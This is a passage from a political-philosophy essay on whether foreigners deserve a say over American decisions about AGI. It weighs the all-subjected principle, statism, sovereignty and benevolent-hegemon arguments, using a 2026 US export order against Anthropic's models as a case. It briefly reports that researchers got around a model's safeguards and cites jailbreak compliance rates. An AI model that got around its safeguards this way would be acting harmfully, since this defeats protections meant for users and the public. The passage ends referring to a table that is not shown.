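
Abizadeh seems right that prevention backed by force is coercion, but it doesn't follow that everyone who is coerced should get a vote. A tourist in Paris is subject to French law for a week, and few people think she should help choose the French president. A later critique, *Democratic Legitimacy and Coercively Enforced Borders*, holds that coercion needs democratic legitimation only for people who are subject to it involuntarily and indefinitely. This condition excludes the tourist, but it less clearly excludes the Zambian, who never chose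 to be subject to American border law and whose subjection has no end date.

### Laws that apply abroad

States also claim to regulate what foreigners do in their own countries. American law, for example, makes it a crime to counterfeit dollars anywhere in the world. In 2016 Goodin argued that because of such extraterritorial laws, the all-subjected principle includes as many people as his reading of the all-affected principle does. If everyone bound by a law should have a say in making it, everyone on earth should have a say in the American counterfeiting law. Defenders of the present franchise often appeal to the all-subjected principle, but *Proximity Principle Adieu* observes that they tend to drop it when they learn how far it would extend the vote.

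One difficulty for the legal version is that a state can claim authority over anyone just by passing a law. If Tuvalu's parliament made it a crime for anyone anywhere to insult its flag, few Americans would think they had gained the right to vote in Tuvalu. The obvious explanation is that Tuvalu could not enforce the law. But then the ability to enforce matters as well as the law's wording, and the legal version starts to turn into the coercive one. This helps Goodin's case against the United States in particular, because the United States can extradite people, freeze their assets and cut them off from American suppliers.

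Instead of giving outsiders a vote, a state could also stop subjecting them to its rules. *Extraterritoriality's Empire* argues that extraterritorial lawmaking violates a people's right to self-determination when it subjects them to norms they have not freely endorsed. On that view, the United States could respect Indonesians' right to self-determination by leaving Indonesian conduct to Indonesian law. This might work for some of an AGI's rules, if each country could set them for systems used on its territory. It would not work for powers that the United States cannot or will not give up.

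### The order of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government tried to cut off all foreigners from an advanced AI model. Anthropic, an AI company in San Francisco, had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, was mostly for vetted organisations. On 12 June the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* quotes its central demand, a licence for any transfer of the models abroad or to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed.

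Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, as The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) explains. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans, but its older models stayed available.

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, on Mondaq, 2026) describes the two legal powers that the letter cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in countries of concern. Lutnick's stated reason was that officials feared military intelligence in China, Russia or similar countries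 could use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But the order applied equally to foreigners with no link to military intelligence, such as a Canadian nurse.

It is doubtful whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export, and a bill to extend its authority to remote access was still before Congress. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the directive's legal backing novel and uncertain.

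Anthropic said in a statement published by MLex (2026) that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. The company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe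 releases, but through a transparent and fair process set out in statute. It said that applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases by the leading developers.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and over 100 American companies and federal agencies got access. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 began to return worldwide the next day, about two and a half weeks after the order. At the same time, and possibly in return, Anthropic promised to cooperate more closely with the US government, including by giving it early access to test its frontier models, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Mythos 5 returned to American organisations first, and Anthropic said it would coordinate with the government before extending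 access to partners abroad.

While the order was in force, Lutnick was travelling with Trump to the Group of Seven summit in France, where he would meet allies whose citizens had just lost access. But the negotiations that ended the order were between Anthropic and American officials. The order applied to Britain even though its AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. Dean Ball, an American and former Trump adviser, made one of the sharper complaints on Britain's behalf, pointing out that the administration favoured selling advanced chips to China while barring Britain from the best American models (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*).

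Within the United States, officials had to answer for the order. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn it. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

### Who was subject to the order?

Suppose the Kenyan engineer in Seattle has a brother in Nairobi who had been using Fable 5 at work. Under the legal version of the principle, the brother has no claim over the order, because it required nothing of him. Lutnick's letter imposed duties on Anthropic and threatened it with penalties, while the brother just lost access to the service.

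The coercive version seems to lead to the same conclusion. Nobody threatened the brother or proposed to use force against him, so Abizadeh's first and fifth conditions are not met. Anthropic was actually coerced, since it complied to avoid the penalties. Abizadeh leaves open whether pre-emptive measures other than force can be coercive, and someone might argue that cutting off a service is one of them. Miller's exception for inadequate options does not apply to the brother, because he could still use Claude Opus 4.8 or a rival company's model.

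American hacking law supports the opposite answer, though less obviously. If the brother tried to regain access by breaking into Anthropic's servers, he would be committing a crime under American law, and US prosecutors do charge people who hack American companies from abroad. Provided he knows this, the law meets all five conditions. On Abizadeh's account, it doesn't matter that he would never try. He is therefore subject to American coercion that keeps the block in place, just as the Zambian with no travel plans is subject to the border.

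This follows from Abizadeh's premises, but it makes Miller's position more attractive, because the same reasoning would give all of humanity a claim over the protection of every American server. A defender could reply that the size of the claim depends on what the coercion keeps from people, as in Abizadeh's graded scheme for borders. The brother lost one good model for less than three weeks and should get very little say. If the holders of an AGI permanently shut a country out of a technology that every modern economy needed, that country's people could have a substantial claim. Miller might have to agree, since those people would no longer have an adequate range of options.

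The factual version gives outsiders the clearest support, though not for a say over the June letter itself, since one order is hardly a structure of governance. But the letter showed that an American official could cut off users all over the world by writing privately to one company. A hospital in Nairobi that builds its work around an American model has to plan for that possibility even if nobody sends another letter. The hospital's claim is to a say over the licensing system, and that claim will get stronger if good substitutes disappear.

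The order also sorted people by nearly the same criterion that determines who votes. It excluded foreigners because they were foreign, though they had no vote with which to respond, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners. Abizadeh makes the same point about borders. The statutory process Anthropic proposed and the licensing framework Rozenshtein suggested Congress create would make such orders less arbitrary for Americans. To satisfy even the narrow reading for outsiders, the framework would also have to let foreign users demand reasons and challenge a decision.

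### Foreign nationals in the United States

The engineer has a much stronger claim than her brother. She pays American taxes, has to obey American law, and can go to an American prison. She is subject to US power on all three versions of the principle, so it supports giving resident foreigners like her a say in American law generally, whether or not anyone builds AGI.

The June order applied to her access through the "deemed export" rule, under which giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule does not treat permanent residents as foreign, so a Kenyan colleague with a green card could lawfully have kept using the model if it had been running, but the engineer, on her work visa, could not. Anthropic's employees on such visas also lost the right to use models their company had built. The exemption of 26 June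 restored that right to them and to foreign staff of the trusted partners, but only for Mythos 5, so a foreigner's access could then depend on her employer.

Other companies would have had to sort their staff in the same way. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises businesses to identify which foreign nationals could access the models, directly or through internal tools.

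The government's legal position was especially weak here. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology, and Harvard Law Review points out that someone who sends a prompt and reads the reply never sees the model's code or its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. If using a model this way is not a release, the department had no authority to restrict foreigners inside the country. The engineer could make this argument in an American court, which partly satisfies the narrow reading's right to contest, but she still has no part in making the law.

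A critic could say that she chose to come and can leave, so her subjection is neither involuntary nor indefinite. That objection is fair in her first month, but it gets weaker with every year that her job and her children's school tie her to Seattle. Giving her a vote would not help her brother unless she considered his interests when voting.

### Power without law

A decisive advantage would make the versions differ more sharply. If an American AGI project became the de facto world government that MacAskill and Hadshar describe, but made no law for Nigeria and issued no threats, Nigerians would go on obeying Nigerian law. Their government, however, could not refuse an American command if one came.

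On the legal version, Nigerians are not subject to the project. This can't be right, because it would give them a weaker claim against unlimited power than against a statute on counterfeit money. It would also let any ruler escape democratic claims by giving private instructions instead of making laws. Abizadeh's principles suggest a solution. He holds that a state may use or threaten force only under public, general and impartially applied laws, and that the people subject to those laws have a right to take part in making them. On his view, the project would act illegitimately if it used force without such laws, and it would owe Nigerians a part in making any it adopted.

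Coercion is harder to establish, because it depends on what the project has authorised. Abizadeh argues that a secret directive authorising a standing force to act against someone subjects her to coercion as much as a published law would, even though a threat that nobody hears puts no pressure on anyone. If the project's board had secretly instructed its AGI to disable any foreign attempt to build a rival, people everywhere would be subject to coercion from that day. If the board had authorised nothing and kept its options open, Nigeria would be no safer, but nobody would be subject to coercion.

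The factual version covers both cases, since the board would dominate Nigerians either way. One objection is that the United States could already defeat most countries, and hardly anyone thinks this gives Tongans a vote on the American defence budget. Some cosmopolitans might accept that it does. A more moderate answer is that weak states can still look for allies, raise the cost of an attack, or rely on American forces being busy elsewhere. A decisive advantage would remove all these protections, so a version of the principle that applies only when they are absent can include Nigerians here without including everyone who has a powerful neighbour.

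Timing is a more serious problem. Nigerians would become subject to the project only once it had the power to ignore them. By then, the decisions that produced this power, such as whether to build AGI and who sits on the board, would already have been made. *Deterritorializing Democratic Legitimacy* makes the related criticism that both principles of inclusion are useful for judging existing institutions but offer little guidance on how people can create new ones democratically. A defender of the all-subjected principle should probably include people whom a project could foreseeably subject, and let them take part before it has a decisive advantage. But someone would then have to predict who those people are, and avoiding such predictions was much of the reason for preferring subjection to affectedness.

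## The case for leaving the decision to the American people

The all-affected and all-subjected principles base a person's claim to a political say on what a power does to her, but statists base it on the relationship between members of a state, and hold that people owe an equal say only to those who share it. On this view, an American decision about AGI could harm a Nigerian, and even wrong her, without giving her a claim to help make it. Most statists still accept that governments must respect foreigners' basic rights. The four main arguments for statism each rely on a different feature of the state.

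### An authority that acts in its members' name

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel gave the best-known argument in *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005). His main subject was economic inequality, but he also counted democracy among the things people can claim only from their own state. Applied to AGI, his argument runs:

1. People have a claim to an equal say over a power only if it coerces them and does so in their name.
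2. The US government has this relationship with Americans but not with outsiders.
3. Outsiders therefore have no claim to an equal say over its decisions about AGI.

A state acts in people's name mainly by making them responsible for what it does. An American whose taxes pay for a weapons programme is partly responsible for it, whether or not she wanted the weapons. Pomona College's *Nagel on Global Justice* (2018), a set of course notes, quotes Nagel's description of citizens as both subjects of the law and "those in whose name its authority is exercised". Nagel thinks a state that makes people responsible for its rules owes them a justification that treats them as equals. A border guard who turns away a migrant doesn't ask him to accept the border as his own law, so the state owes the migrant only respect for his human rights.

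On this view, the engineer's brother in Nairobi had no complaint about the June order unless losing a good AI model violated his human rights, which seems unlikely. The garment worker in Dhaka could claim help if AGI left her destitute, but not a say in how Americans share its profits.

The philosopher Michael Blake relies on coercion alone. In *Distributive justice, state coercion, and autonomy*, Blake (2001) argues that concern about who has more than whom makes sense only among people subject to the same state's coercion. A state's property, tax and criminal laws shape nearly everything its members do, so it has to justify the whole arrangement to each of them. Blake accepts that borders coerce foreigners too, but he thinks each form of coercion needs its own kind of justification. A follower of his could say that the US government owes Nigerians a good reason for any particular intrusion,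 but owes Americans a justification for the whole system of laws they live under.

Nagel's first premise seems to favour tyrants. If a ruler owes people equality only when he rules in their name, one who stops claiming to do so owes them less, a result that the Pomona notes call perverse. Nagel addresses this in a footnote about colonial rule. A colonial power that expects people to uphold its laws, rather than just forcing them to, is in a sense acting in their name even though they have no part in making those laws. This answer covers most dictators, but it also makes it much easier for a foreign power to count as ruling in people's name.

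Another objection is that Nagel leaves too little room between duties of equality and humanitarian duties. Cohen and Sabel (2006), in *Extra rempublicam nulla justitia?*, distinguish strong statism, which holds that only humanitarian duties exist outside a state, from weak statism, which holds that duties of equality arise only within a state but lesser duties can arise elsewhere. They argue that international institutions can owe people a hearing and some consideration of their interests. Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, goes further and applies egalitarian principles to the whole world.

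The second premise is already false for foreign residents like the engineer in Seattle, whose neighbours expect her to uphold American law. It is roughly true for people abroad today, but AGI could make it false for them too.

### People who keep the state running

Andrea Sangiovanni bases duties of equality on reciprocity rather than coercion. In *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007), he imagines that an attack has destroyed a just state's ability to enforce its laws, but people keep paying taxes and obeying the rules. Their duties to each other would surely survive. He concludes that people owe equality in return to those who help provide the basic goods everyone needs to plan a life, such as physical security and a working legal system.

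Sangiovanni was also writing about economic shares, so the argument needs an extra premise to cover a political say, namely that people who jointly sustain these goods should have an equal part in directing the institutions that provide them. The next premise is that Americans, unlike outsiders, sustain the courts, power grid and armed forces on which American AI companies depend. The conclusion is that Americans are entitled to direct AGI built on these foundations.

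The extra premise is open to doubt because contribution seems a poor basis for political rights. Some severely disabled citizens contribute little to public goods, but hardly anyone thinks they should have less say. The claim about Americans also needs correcting because the people who sustain American institutions are not quite the same as those who can vote. The engineer pays taxes in Seattle, while an American who has lived in Lisbon for thirty years may contribute very little.

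The hardest premise to defend may be that outsiders don't contribute. Dutch and Taiwanese firms are essential to the chip supply chain, and people all over the world wrote the text that companies trained their models on. Sangiovanni could reply that selling a machine is ordinary trade, which is different from upholding a legal order. Critics respond that states now provide even basic goods with help from abroad. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, accepts the focus on reciprocity but revises the theory to support egalitarian obligations between countries.

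Reciprocity is also a risky basis for Americans' own claim, because AGI could end the state's need for their contributions. If machines did the work, staffed the army and produced the tax revenue, reciprocity would give ordinary Americans little more claim over AGI than it gives Nigerians. Sangiovanni had no reason to consider this possibility.

### Trust, stable membership and a shared public sphere

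Another group of statists asks what people need in order to govern themselves democratically at all.

1. Democracy requires political equality, which means a roughly equal chance to influence decisions as well as an equal vote.
2. Political equality depends on trust, stable membership and a public sphere where people can hear each other's reasons.
3. States can provide these conditions, but a global electorate, or a new electorate for every decision, cannot.
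4. The members of a state should therefore make its decisions, and outsiders should get protection by other means.

*The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) explains why trust matters in a democracy. The right to vote does little for people who lack the time or information to use it well. Reducing those inequalities takes redistribution, which better-off people are more likely to support if they care about their poorer fellow citizens. Losing voters also have to accept the result, and they do so more readily if they trust the winners to accept defeat in a later election.

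David Miller developed a similar view in *Democracy's Domain* (2009). In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), he points out that the losers of a single vote usually have no influence on its outcome. Over many votes on different subjects, however, each member can expect to be on the winning side fairly often, while people who come together for one decision never get these other chances.

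In 1970, Dahl saw some wisdom in letting Latin Americans take part in US elections, but by the end of the century he had become pessimistic about democracy beyond the state. In *Can international organizations be democratic?* (Dahl, 1999), he wrote that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". Citizens already find it very hard to control their own country's foreign policy, and he saw no reason to think that people in many countries could do better together.

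The United States does not meet the demand for political equality either. Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, argues that critics should compare international institutions with actual democracies instead of ideal ones. He finds the European Union about as democratic as its advanced member states, though he warns against assuming the same of other organisations. Song answers that the failings of large states are no reason to make the electorate larger still. That seems fair, but it makes democracy a matter of degree and does not show that democracy must stop at a national border.

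The evidence on size is mixed. Song cites studies that find the highest turnout in very small countries such as Malta, and little difference among the rest. She also cites a 2006 analysis by Andrew Rose in which larger countries score higher on a widely used index of democracy. She distrusts the index because it rates Switzerland as fully democratic from the 1840s, when women there could not vote. These studies compare countries, so they provide little evidence about an electorate of eight billion.

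Miller's point about repeated votes applies less well to AGI than to ordinary politics. If the decision to build AGI ended in catastrophe or gave someone a decisive advantage, the losing side might have no later votes to win. Dahl's pessimism is also a problem for statists, because if Americans barely control their country's foreign policy, leaving AGI to the American people may in practice mean leaving it to officials.

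The remaining argument is that outsiders can get enough protection without taking part. Miller gives the example of a job applicant, who may have a great deal at stake but can demand only fair consideration, not a seat on the selection committee. Many decisions about who gets early access to a model resemble this case.

But Miller also thinks that a democracy works best when the people who decide, the territory their decisions cover and the subjects they deal with fit together. When they don't, the remedy may be to include more people, limit how far the decisions reach, or move the subject to a higher level of government. Like other critics of extraterritorial laws, he thinks states should mostly stop making such laws. But the United States cannot confine the risk of losing control of an AGI to its own territory. Under Miller's framework, that risk seems to require agreements between governments,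 which he thinks can be legitimate without direct democratic control. Song also recommends treaties in which states limit themselves, and she is open to giving foreigners a voice without an equal vote.

### Self-determination over defence and technology

The argument that American officials actually use is about sovereignty.

1. A people has the right to govern itself, including the right to decide how to defend itself.
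2. AGI will be essential to American defence.
3. Giving outsiders a say over AGI would let them obstruct that defence.
4. Decisions about AGI therefore belong to the American people.

Moravcsik describes an older version of this argument from American "sovereigntists" such as Jeremy Rabkin and John Bolton, who held that a national government is more attentive to its people's values than an international organisation can be. Rodin (2025) offers a philosophical defence in *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*. Replying to Abizadeh, he argues that democratic legitimacy requires acceptance only from a state's own citizens, and that otherwise the question of legitimacy could never be settled.

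The Trump administration issued an executive order in January 2025 that made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published that July, describes a race in which whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards. It supports cooperation with like-minded countries, but says that too many international bodies have promoted burdensome regulations and codes of conduct at odds with American values. The plan offers American technology, including chips and models, to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", but it does not offer them any authority over how American companies develop AI.

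Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States totally rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He repeated the message at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. That month the United States was one of two countries to vote against the membership of a new UN scientific panel on AI, which the US delegate called an overreach of the UN's mandate.

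These statements reject authority above the state but not all agreements between states, and the administration later opened its dialogue with China. They also appeal to national sovereignty, a principle that applies to every country. In the same speech, Kratsios praised "the independence and sovereignty of nations". The *National Security Strategy* of November 2025 says it is natural and just for all nations to put their interests first and guard their sovereignty.

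If Americans may decide for themselves because peoples have a right to self-determination, Brazilians have the same right, and it cannot include a right to end other peoples' self-government. It protects an American decision to use AGI in American schools, but not a decision to disarm Brazil, except perhaps in self-defence. Both peoples could reasonably regard some decisions as their own, such as whether to take a risk that would fall on both, and self-determination alone does not settle which people should prevail.

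AGI will probably matter for defence, particularly if China is close to building it, but this supports American control only over military decisions. The United States does not need sole authority over how economic gains are shared in order to deter an attack. Non-Americans can also have a say without having a veto. The US government can hear their objections to a testing policy, or agree with other governments on a limit that binds them all, without letting Beijing decide when American forces may act.

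These arguments support leaving the decision to the American people, but at the moment companies decide whether to build AGI. None of the arguments gives a chief executive the right to decide on behalf of 340 million Americans, so a statist who takes self-determination seriously should want Congress to legislate.

### What the Manhattan Project shows

Defenders of national control can point out that the United States has built a world-changing technology before without giving any foreign public a say. The Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb between 1942 and 1945. The American public had no say either, and voters re-elected Franklin Roosevelt in November 1944 without knowing that the project existed. A few congressional leaders knew enough to secure its funding, but most members who voted for the money did not know what it was for. Harry Truman, Roosevelt's vice president, got his first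 full briefing on 25 April 1945, almost two weeks after he became president.

One foreign government, Britain's, had a formal veto over the use of the bomb. In the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill promised that neither country would use it against a third country without the other's consent, and Britain consented in July 1945. Both governments had kept the bomb secret from their voters.

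The Manhattan Project is a precedent for executive control in wartime, which is different from a people deciding for itself. Its secrecy may have been justified while the US government feared that Germany would get the bomb first. But the government's acting this way does not show that it had the right to, and the precedent gives American voters as much reason to worry as it gives foreigners.

Later events support the statists more. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority, failed when the Soviet Union rejected it. But governments later limited nuclear weapons by treaty. In 1954 an American test in the Pacific spread fallout over Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and international protests helped bring about the 1963 ban on atmospheric testing. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, most countries agreed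 not to build nuclear weapons, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. These agreements made people in many countries safer without giving any foreigner a vote in the United States.

There are two reasons to be careful about applying this to AGI. The restraint was limited and reversible, and the last treaty capping American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026. The United States also accepted limits on its arsenal only after the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and ended the American monopoly. From then on, each side had something to gain from the other's restraint. A country whose AGI gave it a decisive advantage might never face a rival with anything to offer in return for accepting limits.

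### If one state could rule the others

Anyone who harms outsiders needs a justification, even if those outsiders have no claim to an equal say. Nagel accepts this, since he requires policies towards foreigners to respect their human rights, and so does Miller, who demands due consideration for them. A project that exposed Kenyans to a serious chance of death for the sake of American economic growth would have to justify the risk, and it could not do so just by pointing out that Kenyans are not American citizens. The statist arguments can show at most that the justification need not come through a vote. Whether outsiders can rely on duties owed to them without votes to enforce those duties is a separate question.

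If the project became a de facto world government, Nagel's own theory might support giving outsiders a say. Suppose its board instructed Nigeria to close certain laboratories and install monitoring systems, and expected Nigerians to comply as a matter of duty. The project would then be claiming authority over them, much like the colonial power in Nagel's footnote, and they could demand justice from it as subjects. If the project relied on force alone and claimed no authority, it would not meet Nagel's condition, but it would be conquering Nigeria, which violates the basic rights that he thinks everyone has against everyone.

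A third possibility is harder for Nagel. The project might have the power to rule Nigeria but leave it alone. It would still dominate Nigerians, but on Nagel's view they would have no claim to a say, because the project would make no demands of them and violate none of their basic rights.

Nagel thought that powerful states would probably have to create unjust and illegitimate international institutions before global justice was possible, and that people could then take over these institutions for more democratic purposes. Something like this happened inside many states, where kings built the armies and tax systems that parliaments later controlled. But those kings needed their subjects to fight and pay taxes, and a government with AGI might not, so there is much less reason to expect its subjects to win control later.

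## Legitimacy by good results and the benevolent hegemon

Some defenders of American control accept that it needs a justification outsiders could share, and think good results are enough. If an American AGI brought a Nigerian better medicine, a higher income and protection from worse rulers, she would have most of what she could ask of any power, and a vote might add little. Scholars of international relations have long debated a similar claim about American power in general. They ask whether a benevolent hegemon, a state strong enough to set the rules for others, can rule legitimately.

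### When do good results give a right to rule?

Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, treats output legitimacy as one reason people should obey decisions they dislike. A government can solve problems that individuals, markets and voluntary cooperation cannot, so obeying it gives people more control over their fate. But the results must serve the common interest of the government's own constituency. Scharpf's example is the German central bank, whose interest rates could put French people out of work and had no democratic legitimacy in France, even when they were legitimate in Germany.

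For Scharpf, output legitimacy also requires individual rights, independent courts and accountability to voters, which stop rulers from serving themselves. An American AGI project might treat Indonesians well for years without giving them any of these safeguards, but it would not have output legitimacy in his sense.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers the hegemon a more promising basis for legitimacy, because his account does not depend on membership. According to his "normal justification thesis", one person normally has authority over another if the other would better follow the reasons that already apply to her by accepting that person's directives as binding than by relying on her own judgement. The directives should be based on those reasons, and they replace her own weighing of them.

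Suppose an American project has an AGI that detects epidemics far better than any health ministry, and the project's staff instruct Ghana to close a port. Ghanaian officials already have reason to protect the public. If they would save more lives by obeying than by relying on their own judgment, Raz's thesis suggests that they should obey, even though no Ghanaian chose the project's staff.

However, this authority would be narrow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) explains that Raz's test applies person by person and subject by subject, so being good at detecting epidemics would not give anyone authority over Ghana's schools. Raz also accepts that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. For example, people should choose their own friends even if government psychologists might choose better ones. The same seems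 true of a people's choice of constitution. Raz doubts that even ordinary states have all the authority they claim, so his theory is unlikely to support general rule by a foreign state.

The thesis is also about when people should obey, and most decisions about AGI do not require outsiders to do anything. A company that builds a dangerous system puts Ghanaians at risk without ordering them to do anything, so the thesis cannot show that the company had a right to build it.

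Critics think the test is too easy to pass even where it does apply. In an example that Thomas Christiano adapted from Bernard Williams, the Nazis ask George, who opposes them, to run a chemical weapons factory. He accepts because he would run it worse than anyone else they might appoint. By following their orders incompetently, he does better at what he has most reason to do, slowing production. Yet it seems absurd that this gives the Nazis authority over him. Stephen Darwall similarly argues that clients who would get richer by obeying a financial adviser do not owe her obedience. *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* argues that the test also fails to identify when a democratic government is legitimate. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz defended a modified version but admitted that his account might look too thin.

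### The hegemon that provides order

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger argued in *The World in Depression* (1973) that the slump that began in 1929 was so deep and long because no country was stabilising the world economy. He thought stability required one country to keep its market open to goods that others cannot sell, lend abroad when private lenders stop, and supply emergency credit in a panic. Britain could no longer do this in the 1930s, and the United States could have but would not. Other scholars developed the idea into hegemonic stability theory, which holds that an open world economy depends on a single dominant state.

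Kindleberger was explaining a depression and did not defend anyone's right to rule. The foreign policy writer Robert Kagan went further in "The Benevolent Empire" (1998), arguing that American dominance was better for most of the world than any realistic alternative because Americans saw other countries' security and prosperity as part of their own interest. He expected a world of several equal powers to be more dangerous.

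In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), John Ikenberry argues that other states had good reason to accept the order that the United States built and led after 1945. The United States provided security and open markets, bound itself to rules and institutions, and gave its partners regular ways to influence its decisions. Of these, only security and open markets are good results, so anyone who relies on Ikenberry to defend American control of AGI also has to support giving outsiders some influence.

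In 1985, Duncan Snidal identified a weakness in hegemonic stability theory. A state strong enough to provide order is usually strong enough to make others contribute to it, and it may demand more than the order is worth to them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the order is worth 10 to a small state, and that if it defied the hegemon it would lose the order and suffer a further 30 in punishment. It would hand over as much as 40 rather than resist, which would leave it 30 worse off than if there were no hegemon. The more harm the hegemon can do, the more it can demand, so a decisive advantage in AGI would make this problem much worse. Snidal also argued that a few states can sometimes provide order together without a hegemon.

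### The argument applied to AGI

The AGI version has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Outsiders fare better if the United States controls AGI than under any feasible alternative.
2. If people fare better under a power than under any feasible alternative, it is legitimate for that power to rule them.
3. The United States will go on delivering the benefits.
4. American control of AGI is therefore legitimate for outsiders, even though they have no say in it.

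The third premise is technically part of the first, but it is worth separating because someone could be right about how a well-run American project would treat outsiders and wrong about what later administrations would do.

The best-known proposal of this kind is the "entente" that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, deny it to adversaries and gain military superiority. It would then offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for their support, until even its adversaries did better by accepting than by competing. Amodei proposed this as a strategy and did not claim that good results alone confer a right to rule. But most of the world's people would take part, if at all, by accepting terms that others had set.

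The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, reports that some people privately call the same strategy "hegemony" or "crush China". He thinks the strategy is bad even for Americans, because nobody yet knows how to control the AGI the winner would build.

Amodei has since written more about the dangers of the power he wants democracies to have. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warns that if one country's military owned the most powerful AI, countries without an equivalent could hardly defend themselves, and he compares this to a war between humans and mice. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors he worries about, behind the Chinese Communist Party and ahead of AI companies. According to The Decoder, his central demand is that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries. However, his firmest limits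 are on domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and a ban on spying on Americans does not protect people in other countries.

By June 2026 Amodei had a more detailed plan. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposes that members of the coalition share chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and withhold them from adversaries, so that staying outside becomes "less and less attractive". Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs, and ideally the whole world would join. He says that coordination "could help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries", and mentions shared approval procedures for new drugs, but he does not say how much the coalition should give, and his plan does not oblige it to give anything. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that developing countries appear in the plan only as recipients of benefits, though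 many are among the most exposed to AI-assisted biological and cyber attacks. He argues that people who must follow rules should have some part in writing them.

### Better than which alternative?

The first premise looks strongest if the alternative is Chinese control. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed human enforcers, that AI could remove this limit, and that the Chinese government already uses AI to censor speech and repress minorities. It also reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. In US government tests it cites, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common technique for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

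Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. The figures measure safeguards and openness, which matter to everyone, but they don't show how either government would treat foreigners once it had AGI. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, a forum post by someone who is neither American nor Chinese, asks why people in that position should prefer an American AGI. One commenter replies that the press, courts and elections make reckless decisions harder to hide in the United States. Another expects China to share the wealth more equally, and a third answers that Xi Jinping has criticised "welfarism" and overseen the repression of the Uyghurs.

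The case for preferring American to Chinese control seems fairly strong on this evidence, but it is stronger for Americans than for outsiders because American courts and elections mainly protect Americans. A survey could show whether outsiders prefer American or Chinese control, but not which would be better for them.

However, people seldom have to choose simply between the two countries. As the reply that mentions the press and courts also notes, the realistic options are more often AGI in the United States alone and AGI in the United States followed some months later by AGI in China. Several rival projects would give outsiders other suppliers and make it harder for any one project to rule them. But Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies to release models without prudent safety checks. Outsiders therefore have reason to want a single leader if they mostly fear an accident,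 and rivals if they mostly fear a tyrant.

An allied coalition is a harder alternative to dismiss, because it could keep most American expertise and computing power while adding governments that can object. Amodei, MacAskill and Hadshar all want a coalition. If they are right and a coalition is feasible, the argument's first premise is false.

An option that is infeasible only because the United States rejects it should stay in the comparison. A defender of sole American control could object that a coalition is not feasible because Washington will not share authority, but accepting this argument would let a hegemon improve its own case by refusing every alternative. Similarly, a landowner who blocks every other well in a valley cannot claim credit for the fact that the villagers are better off buying his water than going thirsty.

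The same applies to having no AGI for now. If the United States stopped alone and China continued, China might end up controlling AGI, so the relevant alternative is a joint pause, which would need both countries' consent. Whether outsiders would fare better under a joint pause depends on how dangerous AGI is and how badly they need it. A healthy 20-year-old in Lima can wait longer than someone dying of a disease that AGI might cure.

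Suppose, though, that American control is the best option. The table gives invented scores for how outsiders fare, from 0 (most are dead or destitute) to 100 (nearly all flourish).

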